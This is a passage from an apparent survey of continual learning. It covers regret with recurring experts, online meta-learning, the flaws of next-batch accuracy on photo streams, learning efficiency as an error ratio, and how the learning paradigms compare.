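where T is the number of rounds. The last term is the same in both, and it is the cost of working out when the switches happen. The other terms are the cost of finding the right expert. With 500,000 experts, 40 switches and 4,000 rounds, the cost of finding experts is about 538 without memory. If the comparator uses only five experts, it falls to about 124 with memory, because after the first five searches the learner only has to choose among experts it already knows. If each of the 41 periods needs a different expert, it is 538 again, and memory saves nothing.

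Ideal memory takes far too much computation, but practical algorithms come fairly close. Under mild assumptions, Robinson and Herbster's algorithm has a better guarantee than Fixed-Share whenever at least one expert returns.

Memory also helps little when relearning adds little regret. Assos and colleagues consider learners that adjust d continuous weights as the best solution switches k times among m recurring ones. For losses that curve upwards strongly in every direction, relearning after every switch already gives close to the best possible regret, however often old conditions return. For a broader class of losses, the regret guarantee for relearning grows like d × k, while an ideal learner with memory could achieve m × d + k. With 100 weights, 50 switches and two recurring solutions, that is 5,000 against 250, ignoring constants and logarithms.

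That ideal may be out of reach in practice. The known way to achieve it takes time exponential in d. Assuming a conjecture about how hard it is to find hidden structure in random networks, Assos and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret that grows substantially more slowly than k × √d, even with only two recurring solutions. All these results concern the worst case, so a learner on a real stream may do much better.

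### Online meta-learning

Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*, combine the two fields. Tasks arrive one at a time, as in online learning, but the learner may take some training steps on each task before its test, as in MAML. Its regret is

Σ f_t(U_t(w_t)) − min over w of Σ f_t(U_t(w))

Here w_t is the learner's starting weights for task t, U_t is the training on that task, and f_t is the loss after training. The comparator is the best single *starting point*, which may also be adapted to each task.

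This is a much more demanding comparison when the tasks differ. If tasks A and B from the one-weight example keep alternating, the best fixed model has a loss of 1.60 per pair of tasks, compared with 0.26 for the best starting point after one step on each task.

Follow the meta leader (FTML) always uses the starting weights that would have worked best on all the tasks so far. Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so the average regret per task approaches zero. The proof covers a single small training step and bowl-shaped losses, but the losses of neural networks don't have that shape.

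They therefore also tested a practical version on neural networks. In one sequence of 56 tasks, each task was to recognise handwritten digits with a particular background colour, size and rotation. The number of examples the network needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy, which is time to threshold in Taylor and Stone's terms, fell as FTML was trained on more tasks. It was also lower than for networks trained from scratch, but those networks did about as well once they had all 900 examples of a task. On CIFAR-100, FTML's advantage had likewise mostly disappeared after 2,000 examples. In a third experiment, on estimating the position and angle of objects, FTML improved the final results too.

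All this is forward transfer, measured over a sequence and without the fixed set of training tasks that MAML needs. FTML avoids forgetting by storing the data from every task, so storage and computation grow with the sequence, a limitation that Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments measure performance only on the current task.

Son and colleagues distinguish this from *continual* meta-learning, where the kinds of task change over time and the learner must still adapt quickly to the earlier kinds. A learner could fail by forgetting how to learn a kind of task, even if it doesn't have to remember any particular solution.

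### Next-batch accuracy on real streams

Most continual learning benchmarks have artificial boundaries between tasks. *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021) instead uses 39 million photographs in the order people took them. The network must predict which of about 700 regions each photo comes from. The stream has no separate tasks, but the places and subjects of the photographs keep changing.

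Cai and colleagues report two scores. Next-batch accuracy, which they call average online accuracy, is the accuracy on each new batch of photographs just before the network trains on it. The other score, which they call "backward transfer", is accuracy on held-out photographs from earlier in the stream, although, as in the CLEAR benchmark, it is a plain accuracy with nothing subtracted. Choices that improved one score often made the other worse.

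Part of that conflict may come from a flaw in next-batch accuracy. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested a "blind" classifier that never looks at the images. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, it repeated the previous photograph's label and was right half the time. On the stream of Cai and colleagues, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17 per cent of the time. This probably works so well because people often upload several pictures of the same place in a row.

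A neural network can exploit the same pattern by fitting the latest photographs very closely. The table gives results for networks that Hammoud and colleagues trained either on the latest photographs or on a random selection of all past ones. Retention is accuracy on held-out photographs from the whole stream.

| Training | Landmarks: next batch | Landmarks: retention | Regions: next batch | Regions: retention |
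|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, latest photographs | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Whole network, latest photographs | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Whole network, random past photographs | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

The networks that had forgotten almost everything scored by far the highest on next-batch accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues therefore propose near-future accuracy, which tests networks on photographs further ahead in the stream. They skip the smallest number of photographs that leaves the blind classifier no better than chance, which is 256 for the landmarks and 16,384 for the regions. On the landmarks, switching to this measure lowered the scores of networks trained on the latest photographs by about 70 points. Networks trained on random past photographs kept nearly the same scores and came out well ahead.

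The higher next-batch scores are misleading if researchers treat them as evidence that a network has learned to recognise places. But if a system receives the right label after every photograph and only has to label the next one, 82 per cent is its true accuracy. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023) gives the example of a network that finds a chair by its colour because it has learned that the chair is the only red object in the room. This works only while the camera stays in that room. The paper therefore scores adaptation on the training stream, and generalisation on a separate stream with training switched off.

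Among the methods that Hammoud and colleagues compared, those that retained more also tended to have higher near-future accuracy. This is consistent with the correlation Chen and colleagues found between remembering and forward transfer, and with the theory of regret, since photographs of the same landmarks recur. However, the evidence comes from only a few methods and two streams, and the link might be weaker on a stream without such repetition.

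### Computing time and newer evaluations

In a real stream, new data also keeps arriving while a slow method is still learning. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) accounted for each method's computing time and found that none of the methods it tested could compete with a simple baseline. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) did better than existing methods, with much less computation, by using a network whose features never change. Its method stores the features of past photographs and labels a new photograph by finding the most similar stored features.

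Next-batch scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same photographs. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) almost doubled the best earlier accuracy on the stream of Cai and colleagues. It notes that Cai and colleagues' original results used a version filtered to remove some short-term correlations, while later papers, including itself, used the unfiltered one. Some of the later papers' high accuracy may therefore come from the pattern that the blind classifier exploits.

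Papers from 2026 continue to report the two kinds of score separately. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) tests the model on each data point before training on it, and saves a copy of the model at the end of each period to measure forgetting on held-out data. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), the default system has higher next-batch accuracy than a version of DER++ (97.7 per cent against 97.0), but its accuracy on the tasks learned so far is 1.7 points lower when averaged over the stream and 6.5 points lower at its worst moment.

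Calculating BWT or FWT on a continuous stream requires deciding where one task ends and the next begins. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) identifies this choice as a source of unstable results. Next-batch accuracy doesn't depend on task boundaries, but without a reference model it can't show how much the earlier part of the stream helped.

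## The paradigms compared on one measure

Transfer, multi-task, meta-, online and continual learning each use their own scores, so results from different fields can't be compared directly. Surveys usually compare the fields by listing their properties instead. Learning efficiency, a ratio of two errors, allows a more exact comparison, provided we state which data were used for each error.

### A checklist of aims

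*Continual Lifelong Learning in Natural Language Processing* (Biesialska, Biesialska and Costa-jussà, 2020) compares six paradigms with continual learning. It uses a plus for properties that fit continual learning and a minus for those that don't.

| Paradigm | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Retention | Other properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | + | − | − | − offline, with task boundaries |
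| Multi-task learning | + "positive transfer", − "negative transfer" (no direction) | | | − offline, with task boundaries |
| Meta-learning | + | − | − | − offline |
| Curriculum learning | + | + | + | − offline, with task boundaries |
| Online learning | + | − | − | + learns from a stream; − single task or domain |
| On-the-job learning | + | + | + | + learns from a stream, no task boundaries, open world; − interactive |

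In curriculum learning, the developer orders the tasks or examples from easiest to hardest. A translation system might start with short sentences, for example. In on-the-job learning, a system already in use discovers and learns new tasks as it works, partly by interacting with people. A shop's chatbot might detect that it can't answer a question about a new product, get the answer from an employee and store it. "Open world" means that the system may encounter things that belong to none of the classes it has learned.

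The marks mostly record what each paradigm aims at and tests, rather than findings about models. For example, the minuses for retention in transfer learning and meta-learning don't mean that every such model forgets. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* explains that neither field takes forgetting into account, because researchers assess the models only on the target or test tasks.

A plus doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Transfer learning has a plus for forward transfer, yet Wang and colleagues showed that source data can make a model worse at the target task. Part of the difficulty is that Biesialska and colleagues define forward transfer as reusing earlier knowledge while learning a new task, but backward transfer as *improving* on earlier tasks. A model that does worse because it reuses earlier knowledge would still meet the definition of forward transfer.

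The marks for curriculum learning are harder to defend, even as a description of aims. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, explains that a curriculum ultimately serves the last task, whereas a continual learner has to solve all of them. If so, forgetting the easy tasks doesn't matter once the model has mastered the hard one. Whether the model forgets them depends on the curriculum. It keeps practising the easy examples if they stay in the training set as harder ones are added, but nothing protects what it learned in the early stages if each stage replaces the one before.

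On-the-job learning gets nearly every plus because it is defined as having these abilities. A chatbot that simply trained on each day's conversations could forget as badly as any other network. Continual learning would also fail some of its own criteria if the marks described actual systems. Biesialska and colleagues note that current systems often give up at least one of the desired properties. Many make several passes over the data, and many are given the number of tasks at the start.

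*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) goes further and treats the related paradigms as subsets of continual learning that differ mainly in how researchers evaluate them. It also shows that the aims of continual learning have changed. Sebastian Thrun's 1990s definition of lifelong learning required only that knowledge from earlier tasks help with the next one, so performance on the earlier tasks could decline. Zhiyuan Chen and Bing Liu later made preserving knowledge an explicit goal. Under Thrun's definition, lifelong learning would have had a minus for retention, as transfer learning does.

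### Four meanings of online learning

Researchers disagree about what online learning is, so its marks depend on whose definition we use.

| Source | The data | The task |
|---|---|---|
| Biesialska and colleagues | A stream whose distribution drifts | A single task or domain |
| Aljundi (2019), in *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* | A stream of independent samples from one distribution | A single task or domain |
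| Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* | A stream whose distribution may change | A single task, fixed in advance |
| Lesort | Single examples, with an update after each one | Any sequence that continual learning allows |

Aljundi defines online learning as learning from a stream in which every example is a fair sample from the same distribution. There are no earlier and later tasks, so we can't measure forward or backward transfer, only how fast the learner improves. If the distribution drifts, we can divide the stream into periods and measure transfer between them. Lesort treats online learning as continual learning with a batch size of one, so every score for continual learning applies to it.

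Geisa and colleagues are not entirely consistent about online learning. They classify it as "in-distribution", meaning that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Elsewhere they write that the data distribution may change in online learning, whereas in continual learning anything else about the task may change as well.

The minus for retention is also doubtful, since the algorithms of Robinson and Herbster retain old knowledge in order to lower their regret.

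"Online" can therefore refer to how often the learner updates, whether the data change, or whether the learner is tested on each example just before training on it. A paper that reports transfer in an online setting should specify all three.

### Learning efficiency

Vogelstein, Dey and colleagues, in *Simple Lifelong Learning Machines*, measure transfer by training the same learner on two different collections of data and comparing its errors on one task. Geisa and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, turned this into a general definition. The learning efficiency for a task is

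LE(S, S′) = E(S) / E(S′)

where E(S) is the learner's expected error on the task after training on the data S, and S′ is usually S plus some further data. A value above 1 means that the further data helped, and a value below 1 means that they did harm. Many papers report the logarithm instead, which is positive for help and negative for harm.

Both errors must come from the same learner with the same settings. The negative transfer gap of Wang and colleagues follows a similar rule, but it uses the difference between the errors, whereas learning efficiency uses their ratio. Geisa and colleagues allow settings to vary with the amount of data, as long as both models follow the same schedule.

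When tasks arrive in order, the efficiency splits into two factors. Suppose a learner meets five tasks, and we test it on task 3.

| Training data | Error on task 3 |
|---|---|
| Task 3 only | 0.20 |
| Tasks 1 to 3 | 0.16 |
| Tasks 1 to 5 | 0.25 |

The forward factor divides the first error by the second, and the backward factor divides the second by the third:

forward: 0.20 / 0.16 = 1.25

backward: 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64

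overall: 0.20 / 0.25 = 1.25 × 0.64 = 0.80

Training on the earlier tasks reduced the error on task 3, but training on the later tasks increased it by more, so the learner ends with a higher error on task 3 than if it had trained on that task alone.

The same errors correspond to accuracies of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.75, which give a forward gain of 4 points, a backward loss of 9 and an overall loss of 5. The overall change (−5) is the sum of Pan and colleagues' forward transfer score (+4) and BWT (−9), so learning efficiency is the multiplicative version of that sum. Neither version uses the zero-shot FWT from 2017.

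Dividing gives much more weight to tasks that the learner already does well. Reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 gives an efficiency of 2, while reducing it from 0.50 to 0.49 gives 1.02, although accuracy rises by one percentage point in each case. If the final error is zero, the ratio is undefined.

A learner with a higher efficiency can still make more mistakes than one with a lower efficiency. A learner whose error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 has an efficiency of 2, while one whose error stays at 0.10 has an efficiency of 1 but makes half as many mistakes. Geisa and colleagues chose the ratio to separate gains from other tasks' data from performance that comes from good design or efficient use of the task's own data. Papers should report the errors alongside the efficiency.

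Their definition of forgetting is broader than the usual one. They say that a learner has forgotten about a task whenever adding data raises its expected error on that task. Misleading source data in transfer learning would then cause "forgetting" even if the learner had never known the target task. Negative transfer is the better name for that case. (They also write that they had never seen a formal definition of forgetting, but Chaudhry and colleagues had published their formula three years earlier.)

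### A choice of data sets and weights

With this ratio, Geisa and colleagues describe each paradigm by the two collections of data it compares and by the tasks that count.

| Paradigm | S | S′ | Tasks that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a single task | What the learner had before training | The task's training data | That task |
| Transfer learning | Target data | Target and source data | The target task |
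| Multi-task learning | Each task's own data | Data from all the tasks | All the tasks, known in advance |
| Meta-learning | Each task's own data | Data from all the tasks so far | May include tasks not yet seen |
| Continual learning, forward | Each task's own data | Data up to and including that task | Tasks from a stream |
| Continual learning, backward | Data up to and including that task | Data from all the tasks | Tasks from a stream |

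Every task has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Multi-task learning becomes transfer learning if all the weight is on one task, and meta-learning if some of it is on tasks the learner hasn't seen. Multi-task and continual learning use the same overall ratio, with each task's own data in S and all the data in S′. The order of the tasks lets us split that ratio into a forward and a backward factor.

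Geisa and colleagues count a learner as successful if the weighted average of its efficiencies is above 1. We can apply this to the network from the three-task example, again assuming that separately trained models score 0.91 on task 2 and 0.90 on task 3:

- **Task 1:** 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33
- **Task 2:** 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90
- **Task 3:** 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25

With equal weights the average is 0.83, so the network fails as a continual learner. The same network, with the same errors, succeeds as a transfer learner when all the weight is on task 3. Geisa and colleagues also define a strong form of success, in which the learner must pass with every choice of weights, so every task must benefit.

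Averaging ratios can mislead, however. Suppose a learner has an error of 0.10 on each of two tasks when it trains on them separately, and errors of 0.05 and 0.20 after training on both. The efficiencies are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the learner passes. But its mean error has risen from 0.10 to 0.125, and Geisa and colleagues describe the learner's goal as minimising the weighted sum of the errors. Averaging the logarithms would at least give zero here, since one error halved and the other doubled.

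Curriculum learning isn't one of the defined paradigms, but the same ratio can cover it. S would be the training examples in shuffled order, and S′ the same examples ordered from easy to hard. This comparison separates the effect of order from that of the extra data in the easy stages.

They also distinguish lifelong from continual learning, though most researchers treat the two as synonyms. In their definition of lifelong learning, the weight on each skill can change over time. A frog no longer needs to swim like a tadpole, so the weight on that skill drops to zero and forgetting it is not penalized. The learner's resources can also change, growing in youth and shrinking in old age. They know of no algorithm that can handle all of these changes.

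### Limits on computation

Geisa and colleagues also require a genuine continual learner to do better on storage "and/or" time than a learner that stores all its data and retrains from scratch whenever more arrives. Accuracy scores don't measure this. If the data come in equal batches, the retraining learner will have processed 55 batches' worth of examples by the tenth batch and 5,050 by the hundredth. Its total training time therefore grows with the square of the amount of data, and its storage grows in proportion to the data.

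By their account, the original forms of EWC and Progressive Networks both fail. EWC adds a separate penalty for each earlier task, which slows every later training step, and Progressive Networks need ever more connections between columns.

The "and/or" affects whether a method that keeps all its old examples can count as continual learning. Such a method fails if a learner has to do better on both storage and time, but it qualifies if either is enough and it trains efficiently. Two papers can therefore report the same errors for a method but differ on whether it counts as continual learning.

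Studies differ in more than computation. Geisa and colleagues list nine components of a learning problem that can change from task to task, including the possible inputs, the possible answers and the measure of risk. Two options for each component would give 512 different problems that researchers could call continual classification. Using the same formula doesn't make results from different problems comparable, so Geisa and colleagues ask authors to state exactly which problem they are solving.

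### Positive on average, harmful half the time

Learning efficiency is calculated from expected errors, which are averages over all the training sets a learner might receive. An average can hide frequent harm, and Geisa and colleagues give an example with a single threshold.

Each input is a number between 0 and 1. In the target task, the right answer is "low" up to 0.8 and "high" above it. The learner has no examples of this task, so without other data it can only guess, and its error is 0.5. It then receives many examples from another source, where the threshold is either 0.7 or 0.1 with equal probability, and it adopts that threshold.

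| Threshold in the other data | Error on the task | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Much better |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | Worse |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | Better |

The efficiency is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so transfer is positive. But the other data do harm in half the runs, and collecting more of them would not help, because they would only confirm the wrong threshold. Someone who has to use a model after training it once has reason to care about this risk as well as the average. Geisa and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard: with enough extra data, the probability that they reduce the error must be as close to 1 as we like.

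Even meeting that standard doesn't guarantee a good result. In their other example, the task's threshold can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1, and all the examples come from a source with a threshold of 0.6. A learner that adopts 0.6 has an error between 0.1 and 0.4, so it reliably beats guessing. But it cannot find the right threshold, because the examples are the same whichever threshold is right. Classical theory shows that when all the data come from the task itself, if learners can reliably beat chance on a problem, they can also learn it almost perfectly. This is no longer true when the data come only from other tasks, which limits some kinds of zero-shot generalisation however much data there is.

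An average over inputs can hide harm too. A learner may improve on most photographs and get worse on those taken at night, and its expected error will show only the net effect.

These results describe what transfer can look like, but they don't predict when it will occur. Geisa and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem stating when a given learner can solve a given problem of this kind. They also note that their framework needs separate tasks and samples, which animals don't have. For example, it isn't clear how many tasks a person is doing when they read in a chair while keeping their balance and listening to the room.

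### Ensembles of representations

Vogelstein and colleagues used learning efficiency to test a method that they designed for transfer in both directions. It divides a model into encoders, which turn inputs into features, and voters, which turn features into class probabilities. When a new task arrives, the method takes four steps:

1. It trains a new encoder on the new task's data and then freezes it.
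2. It runs the new data through every encoder, old and new, and trains a voter for the new task on each one's output.
3. It runs the *stored* data from earlier tasks through the new encoder and trains additional voters for those tasks.
4. To classify an example, it averages the votes for that example's task over all the encoders.

The second step makes forward transfer possible, and the third, which Progressive Networks lack, makes backward transfer possible.

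Vogelstein and colleagues built one version from neural networks (SynN) and one from random forests (SynF). Each decision tree in a forest divides the possible inputs into cells, which serve as the encoder. Each task has its own voter, a record of how often each class occurs in each cell.

A small experiment shows why this separation helps. In the first task, points in a plane belong to one class if they are mostly in the upper right or lower left, and to another class if they are mostly in the other two quarters. The second task reverses every answer. An ordinary forest that trained on 750 examples of the first task and then received examples of the second started out almost completely wrong on the second, and got worse at the first as it adapted. SynF improved on both. Osgood's surface puts identical stimuli with opposed responses at the point of greatest harm, but SynF shares only the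 division into quarters and keeps the answers separate. (It also had the identity of each task, which the ordinary forest lacked.)

Learning a new task can hurt performance on an earlier one even when the encoders are frozen. Vogelstein and colleagues rotated the second task and measured its effect on the first, with 100 examples of each. The logarithm of the backward factor was about +0.18 without rotation, fell to about −0.11 at 45 degrees, and returned to +0.18 at 90 degrees, where the boundaries coincide again. At 45 degrees, the new cells cut across the old classes, so their votes mostly add noise to the average. Forward transfer was still positive in a related test at 45 degrees, because trees have trouble with diagonal boundaries and the cells from the easier first task helped somewhat.

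On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks with 500 training examples each, both ensembles showed positive forward and backward transfer. Progressive Networks and another growing network, DF-CNN, avoided catastrophic forgetting but had no positive backward transfer, and each ended with an overall efficiency below 1 on at least one task. Both ensembles also transferred in both directions on recordings of spoken digits, with each of six speakers as a separate task.

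Part of the benefit may come from size, because SynF grows from 10 trees to 100 over ten tasks and larger forests tend to be more accurate. Vogelstein and colleagues checked this by giving each single-task forest as many trees as SynF had when it reached that task. Forward transfer was then positive only after several tasks. The change could not affect backward transfer, which they report as unchanged, because the backward factor compares SynF with its own earlier state, not with the single-task forest.

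When they shuffled the class labels in tasks 2 to 9, backward transfer to task 1 stayed about the same. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that task 1 gains from having more encoders, whether or not those encoders contain knowledge about other classes. Comparing the final SynF with a forest of 100 trees trained only on task 1 would help to settle this.

The method stores all the old data, adds an encoder for every task and runs every encoder to make a prediction. It also needs the identity of the task. Its main advantage over retraining from scratch is that training time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. With 5,000 examples per task, replay methods also transferred both forward and backward, and retraining one network on all the data was more accurate than either ensemble, though much slower. SynN and SynF meet the efficiency condition of Geisa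 and colleagues only if better training time alone is enough. Under the more common definition of continual learning, which limits access to earlier data, they solve an easier problem.

### What each paradigm leaves untested

For each paradigm, the table gives a comparison that would measure transfer and describes what the usual tests cover. The blind spot in the last row is based on a criticism by Mundt and colleagues that most continual learning benchmarks test only on data like the training data, even though neural networks often give confident wrong answers to unfamiliar kinds of input.

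| Paradigm | Data access | Comparison that measures transfer | Directions usually scored | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Source data or a model trained on them, then target data | Target task learned with and without the source | Source to target | Losses on the source tasks |
| Multi-task learning | All tasks' data throughout | Each task learned with the others and alone | Between tasks, with no order in time | Tasks that arrive later |
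| Meta-learning | Many training tasks at once, then a few examples of a new one | New task learned from the prepared starting point and from an ordinary one | Training tasks to new tasks | Forgetting, and new tasks unlike the training tasks |
| Curriculum learning | Data in an order that the developer chooses | Same data from easy to hard and shuffled | Easy stages to the final task | Forgetting of the easy stages |
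| Online learning | One example or small batch at a time | A learner that keeps its experience and one that starts afresh | Past data to the next prediction | Loss of skills that the stream no longer requires |
| On-the-job learning | Data that arrive during use, including people's answers | The same system with and without learning during use | Both, as an aim | How much of the gain comes from human help |
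| Continual learning | Tasks in sequence, with limited access to old data | Each task learned alone, after the earlier tasks and after all tasks | Forward and backward | Inputs that belong to no known task |
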